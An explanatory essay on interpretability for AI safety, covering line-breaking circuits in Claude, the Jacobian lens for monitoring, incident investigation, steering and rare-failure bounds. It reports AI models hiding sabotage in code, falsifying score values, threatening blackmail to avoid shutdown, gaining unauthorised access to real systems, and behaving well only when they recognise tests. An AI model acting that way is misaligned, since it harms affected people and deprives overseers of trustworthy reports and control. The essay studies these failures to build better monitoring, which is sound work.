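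Several attention heads build this curve together. At the start of a line, each head attends to the previous line break. After a number of tokens that differs by head, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Whether a head still attends to the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head multiplies this by about four characters per token, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

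Claude stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and other heads compare the two. A simplified version with circles shows how they can do it. Suppose the count $i$ is at angle $wi$ and the width $k$ is at angle $wk$. If a head rotates the count by a further $w\epsilon$ and multiplies the two vectors together, its score is

$\cos w(k - i - \epsilon)$,

which is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. This works for any line width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing as the line fills up and has no peak to mark the end.

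Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights. They passed the probe directions for count and width through the matrices of one head, and each count lined up with a slightly larger width. That head's output is similar with 5 or 17 characters left, so the head can't measure the remaining space by itself. Two more heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the three outputs together distinguish every distance to the end of the line in the range that matters.

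The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the word Claude is about to write. Near the end of the model, Claude represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time. Some of the mistakes come from Claude's guesses about the next word.

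### Testing the line-breaking account

Deleting the six dimensions that represent the character count made Claude much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the activations for one count with the average activations for another changed whether Claude started a new line. Deleting or replacing the representation of the space left on the line had similar effects.

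Gurnee and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, using text designed to disrupt the heads. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to code, they also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark a place where counting might reasonably restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium sentence without changing the length of the line, Claude no longer predicted the line break reliably. They tested 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that received more attention from the heads tended to be more disruptive. This failure follows from how the heads count, so a list of the variables would not have suggested it.

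The account still doesn't explain how Claude arrives at a single line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. The researchers also say they made little progress when they first tried to solve the task with only probes and interventions. They were training probes for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width, and they found the right quantities only after looking at an attribution graph.

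Later work has begun to check these findings. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up on open models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. Automatic labels for the features often failed to identify their role in counting. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests an idealised helix as the representation of the count. Deleting this helix from layer 5 made little difference over the normal range of line widths, but errors grew as lines got wider. When a model was fine-tuned to put the count on the helix, its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on line breaking itself. The idealised helix may miss part of the real curve, or a better count may help little unless the later steps learn to use it.

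### From one prompt to a rule

The line-breaking study avoids some of the limits of a single graph because it checked the heads on many texts and widths, but all those texts used the same line-breaking task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined what the same heads do in ordinary text, still in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. It found that one of the heads that measure line width also connects the parts of long words that the model splits into several tokens, and the parts of years, which the model reads as "1" followed by three digits.

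To study how an attention head handles years, Luger and colleagues split up its attention scores on individual examples. The head matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. They then tried each year in turn in the same sentence. The head attended strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the explanations of single examples had revealed this cut-off.

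## Which safety uses need the variables and which need the algorithm

Someone who has to predict how that attention head will treat 1990 needs to know about the cut-off at 1986, but someone who only wants to know whether Claude is reading a year does not. Safety work includes both kinds of question, and the companies that build large models have lately put more effort into the kind that seems to need less knowledge of the algorithm.

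According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. As of 3 December 2026, it gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research mostly involves monitoring models for misaligned intentions they don't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

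One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers now catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, and this may stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to the need to explain recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

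### Spotting an unspoken intention

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published in July, introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the definition. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would change the final layer at that position or a later one, $t'$. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

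$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

Multiplying a vector of activations by this matrix, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word. On a single prompt, the calculation would mix Claude's general readiness to say a word with how it was using the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps only the general readiness. The lens therefore finds variables but, by design, discards information about the steps that use them.

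J-space is Anthropic's name for the patterns it finds. They make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and a few dozen concepts are active at a time. When Claude read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned, "ERROR" appeared in the J-space. When researchers asked Claude to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

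The researchers also replaced one pattern with another to see whether Claude's answers would follow:

| Task | Swap | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France to China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
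| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The France swap also changed the language, continent and currency correctly, so several later computations read the same variable. The last row is an exception, because Claude uses the language of the passage when it continues it but doesn't get that information from the J-space. Similarly, deleting the whole J-space reduced Claude's multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

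For monitoring, the best evidence comes from a model that Anthropic's researchers trained to misbehave and that learned to hide flaws in the code it wrote. As it began to answer routine programming requests, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even in cases where nothing looked wrong with the code. An unmodified model's J-space contained no such words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as the model entered falsified values into a score file. In both cases, someone reading the J-space could tell that something was wrong without knowing how the model chose its code or numbers.

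Another of Anthropic's examples suggests that a simple alarm could give false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in its J-space as it read the emails, but Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail in this scenario. It may only have noticed the opportunity. To distinguish noticing an opportunity from intending to take it, a monitor needs some information about what later layers do with the variable, or at least many examples of how such runs end.

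False alarms matter because developers have to monitor so many runs. In one search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would raise about 481,000 false alarms.

The tools for reading variables are improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups with poor readouts. This version shows the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the Opus 4.6 audit, these descriptions revealed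 cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding.

### Investigating a past incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Finding the incidents didn't require interpretability. Anthropic found three by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. A later scan of 481 million transcripts looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

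Interpretability can then help determine whether the model believed it was in a simulation. The Google DeepMind interpretability team makes a similar distinction between a model that is scheming and one that is confused, because the two call for very different responses. Such a belief is a variable, so an investigator can look for it in the activations, remove it, and rerun the episode to see whether the model still attacks.

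Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The other 34 runs are a natural comparison because a variable that explains the behaviour should be weaker or absent in them.

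A developer can know what a model believed in nine runs without knowing how to prevent another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That may well be right, but it describes tendencies without explaining what triggers the motivated reasoning. A developer who retrains the model needs to know the trigger to judge whether the problem is gone or has only stopped appearing in tests.

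### Steering behaviour

Steering means changing a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. Anthropic needed to do this when it tested Sonnet 4.5 before release, because the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that encoded this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The July study found something similar in the blackmail scenario, where Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened the executive after researchers switched off words such as "fake" and "fictional".

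These edits required a direction but not an explanation of how Claude recognises a test. They were enough to show that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is harder to interpret, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and a model with one variable removed may not behave like one that represents the situation as real.

Choosing what to edit seems to require some knowledge of connections. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. This fits the J-space results, since in some parts of the network J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons based on both what activates them and what they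 add to the residual stream. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Developers usually judge success by whether the model starts failing questions on the subject. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. The model would fail the questions either way, so test scores alone can't show whether the knowledge is gone or might come back under the right conditions.

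### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The pragmatic and ambitious camps differ most in their predictions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, while partial understanding has already been useful. They want researchers to choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure progress on a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. They don't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time.

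The team bases part of its argument on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders could reconstruct activations, but in hindsight it was unclear what the scores meant. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to generalize better than an ordinary probe to unfamiliar kinds of input, but the classifier mostly didn't.

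Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues for the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and he thinks many pragmatic methods "will definitely break at some point". People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

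Gao thinks ambitious work has good tests of progress too, and that the strictest ones leave plenty of room for improvement because every existing technique scores zero on them. He hopes for a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. A reader replied that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader also asked how the ambitious camp differs from the pragmatic one if it settles for answers that are merely more robust. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible.

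For safety, the question is whether a variable that tracks a behaviour on tested inputs will also track it on other inputs when nobody knows the algorithm. If it usually does, a developer can validate a monitor based on it on a good range of cases and then rely on that monitor. If it often doesn't, the monitor is most likely to fail in the unfamiliar situations it was meant for.

Some of the evidence favours the pragmatists. The same France-to-China swap worked for four different questions, and the sabotage model could be identified from its J-space even on requests where it wasn't visibly sabotaging anything. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired during pretraining, so a label can remain useful after a model changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents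 without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

The Spanish passage is evidence for the other side, because the variable predicted some uses of the language but had no effect on another. According to Anthropic, Claude has practised continuing text so much that it does so automatically. The worry is that a harmful behaviour could become equally practised and leave no trace in the J-space. This didn't happen in the sabotage model, but that is one model with one kind of training. Sensible variables also stopped tracking the right quantity on unusual text in the line-breaking heads distracted by "@@" and in the bracket-matching model that averaged instead of counting.

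Training can also change when a concept appears in the J-space. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine, "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained Claude model while the model was still processing the message. Before post-training, the word appeared only once the model began its reply. A monitor built for one version would therefore have detected the warning late in the other.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space, and removing those patterns mostly undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the variables affect behaviour, but it also means that developers can shape what the lens displays. Another reader of Gao's essay raised a related danger, that using an interpretability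 signal to correct a model gives it an incentive to obscure the signal. Understanding the model's algorithm might make the signal harder to obscure, though nobody has shown this in a large model.

Relying on the variables alone looks sound when the situation is familiar and the behaviour demonstrably depends on the variable. The case for recovering the algorithm is strongest where developers can't collect test cases, because the situation doesn't exist yet or the failure is extremely rare.

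### Bounding the chance of a rare failure

If a model passes a million random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about three inputs in a million. For a model that handles billions of requests, this still allows thousands of failures. The Alignment Research Center wants to do better by inferring the failure rate from what Winer calls "facts about the learned algorithm itself". It hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

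A list of variables may not be enough to show that failures are rare. Suppose a model fails only when two variables, $u$ and $v$, are both high, and each is high on one input in 100,000. If they are independent, the model fails once in ten billion inputs. In a million tests, $u$ will be high about ten times. If $v$ is low on all ten, we can say with 95% confidence only that $v$ is high at most 26% of the time when $u$ is. That bounds the failure rate at 2.6 per million, hardly better than the three per million we could get from a million tests without a failure and no interpretability.

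The researcher could check 10,000 inputs on which $u$ is high, and if none failed, the bound would drop to three in a billion. But finding those inputs by chance would take about a billion runs, which would give the same bound anyway. The researcher could use fewer runs only by knowing which inputs make $u$ high and how common they are, which requires knowing something about how the model computes $u$. Likewise, someone who knew that the model computes $u$ and $v$ from unrelated parts of the input could just multiply the two rates.

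Winer illustrates the general point with deception. Checking neurons one at a time could not rule out deception, because no single neuron can be deceptive and the deception would lie in how neurons interact. He wants to break a model into simple pieces that can't "conspire" with one another.

The argument shows that variables alone give weak bounds, but not that anyone can get strong ones from the algorithm. The center's estimates have so far worked best on networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as physicists and mathematicians tend to assume. For example, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can deduce the rate from how the model works. The director thinks this is because the model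 is complex, not because the deduction is impossible in principle. The second, riskier bet is that finding such explanations isn't much harder than training the networks, which the director rates at less than even odds.

Being able to explain a model's behavior would also help predict it. A model might be truthful throughout training only because it believes it is being trained. Someone who could explain why it was truthful would see that condition and know when to stop trusting the model. The center's director estimates about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
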